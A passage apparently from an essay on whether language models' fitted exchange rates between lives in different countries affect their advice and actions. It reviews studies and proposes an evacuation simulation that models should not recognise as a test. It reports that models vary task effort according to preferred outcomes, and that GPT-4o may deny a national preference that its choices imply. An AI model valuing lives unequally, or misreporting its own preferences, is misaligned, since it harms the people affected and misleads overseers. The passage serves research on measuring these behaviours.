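The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference. But the experiment tests whether a model does better work when the work leads to an outcome it prefers, and a model could allocate lives unfairly without doing so.

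A model's advice is a closer test of its behavior than its answers to a questionnaire. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, studied whether models' preferences between entities carry over to other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman report that these preferences matched the models' donation advice and patterns of refusal, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money, which is a further reason not to assume that preferences affect only questionnaire answers.

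So some preferences do affect what models advise and do, but none of these experiments shows a model giving up several lives in one country to save one in another when it advises or acts. There is little evidence either way on whether these rates affect real decisions.

### A measurement that would decide

The fitted utilities could describe a scale the model uses when it chooses, or they could summarise many separate responses to the wording of each question. Economists can likewise estimate a value of a statistical life from the wages of workers who have never thought about such a value. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the utilities from activity inside the models, more accurately in larger ones. This is some evidence for an internal scale, but the activity could contain that information without the model using it to choose.

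Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright. Its choices can still imply a rate at which it trades lives in one country for lives in another, just as an official's decisions can imply a price for a life that she never stated.

A better test would have a model allocate something scarce, such as places on medical evacuation flights, in a realistic simulation that it has no reason to recognise as a test. The model should be free to reason and to propose a lottery. The researchers would first fit its exchange rates from forced choices and publish their predictions. At a rate of 7.4 to 1, for example, they would predict that the model will evacuate one person from P before five from Q, whereas a model that counts lives equally would evacuate the five. Offering nine people from Q would not distinguish the two possibilities, because the model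 would evacuate the nine in either case.

The researchers could then retrain a copy of the model so that its forced choices treat the countries equally, and repeat the allocation task. Mazeika and colleagues have shown that such retraining is possible by raising a small model's agreement with a simulated citizens' assembly on forced choices from 73.2% to 90.6%. If retraining also changed whom the model evacuated in several contexts, that would be good evidence that the forced choices and the evacuations share a cause. If neither version of the model evacuated people according to the original rates, the rates would be evidence about the questionnaire but would reveal little about how the model treats people.
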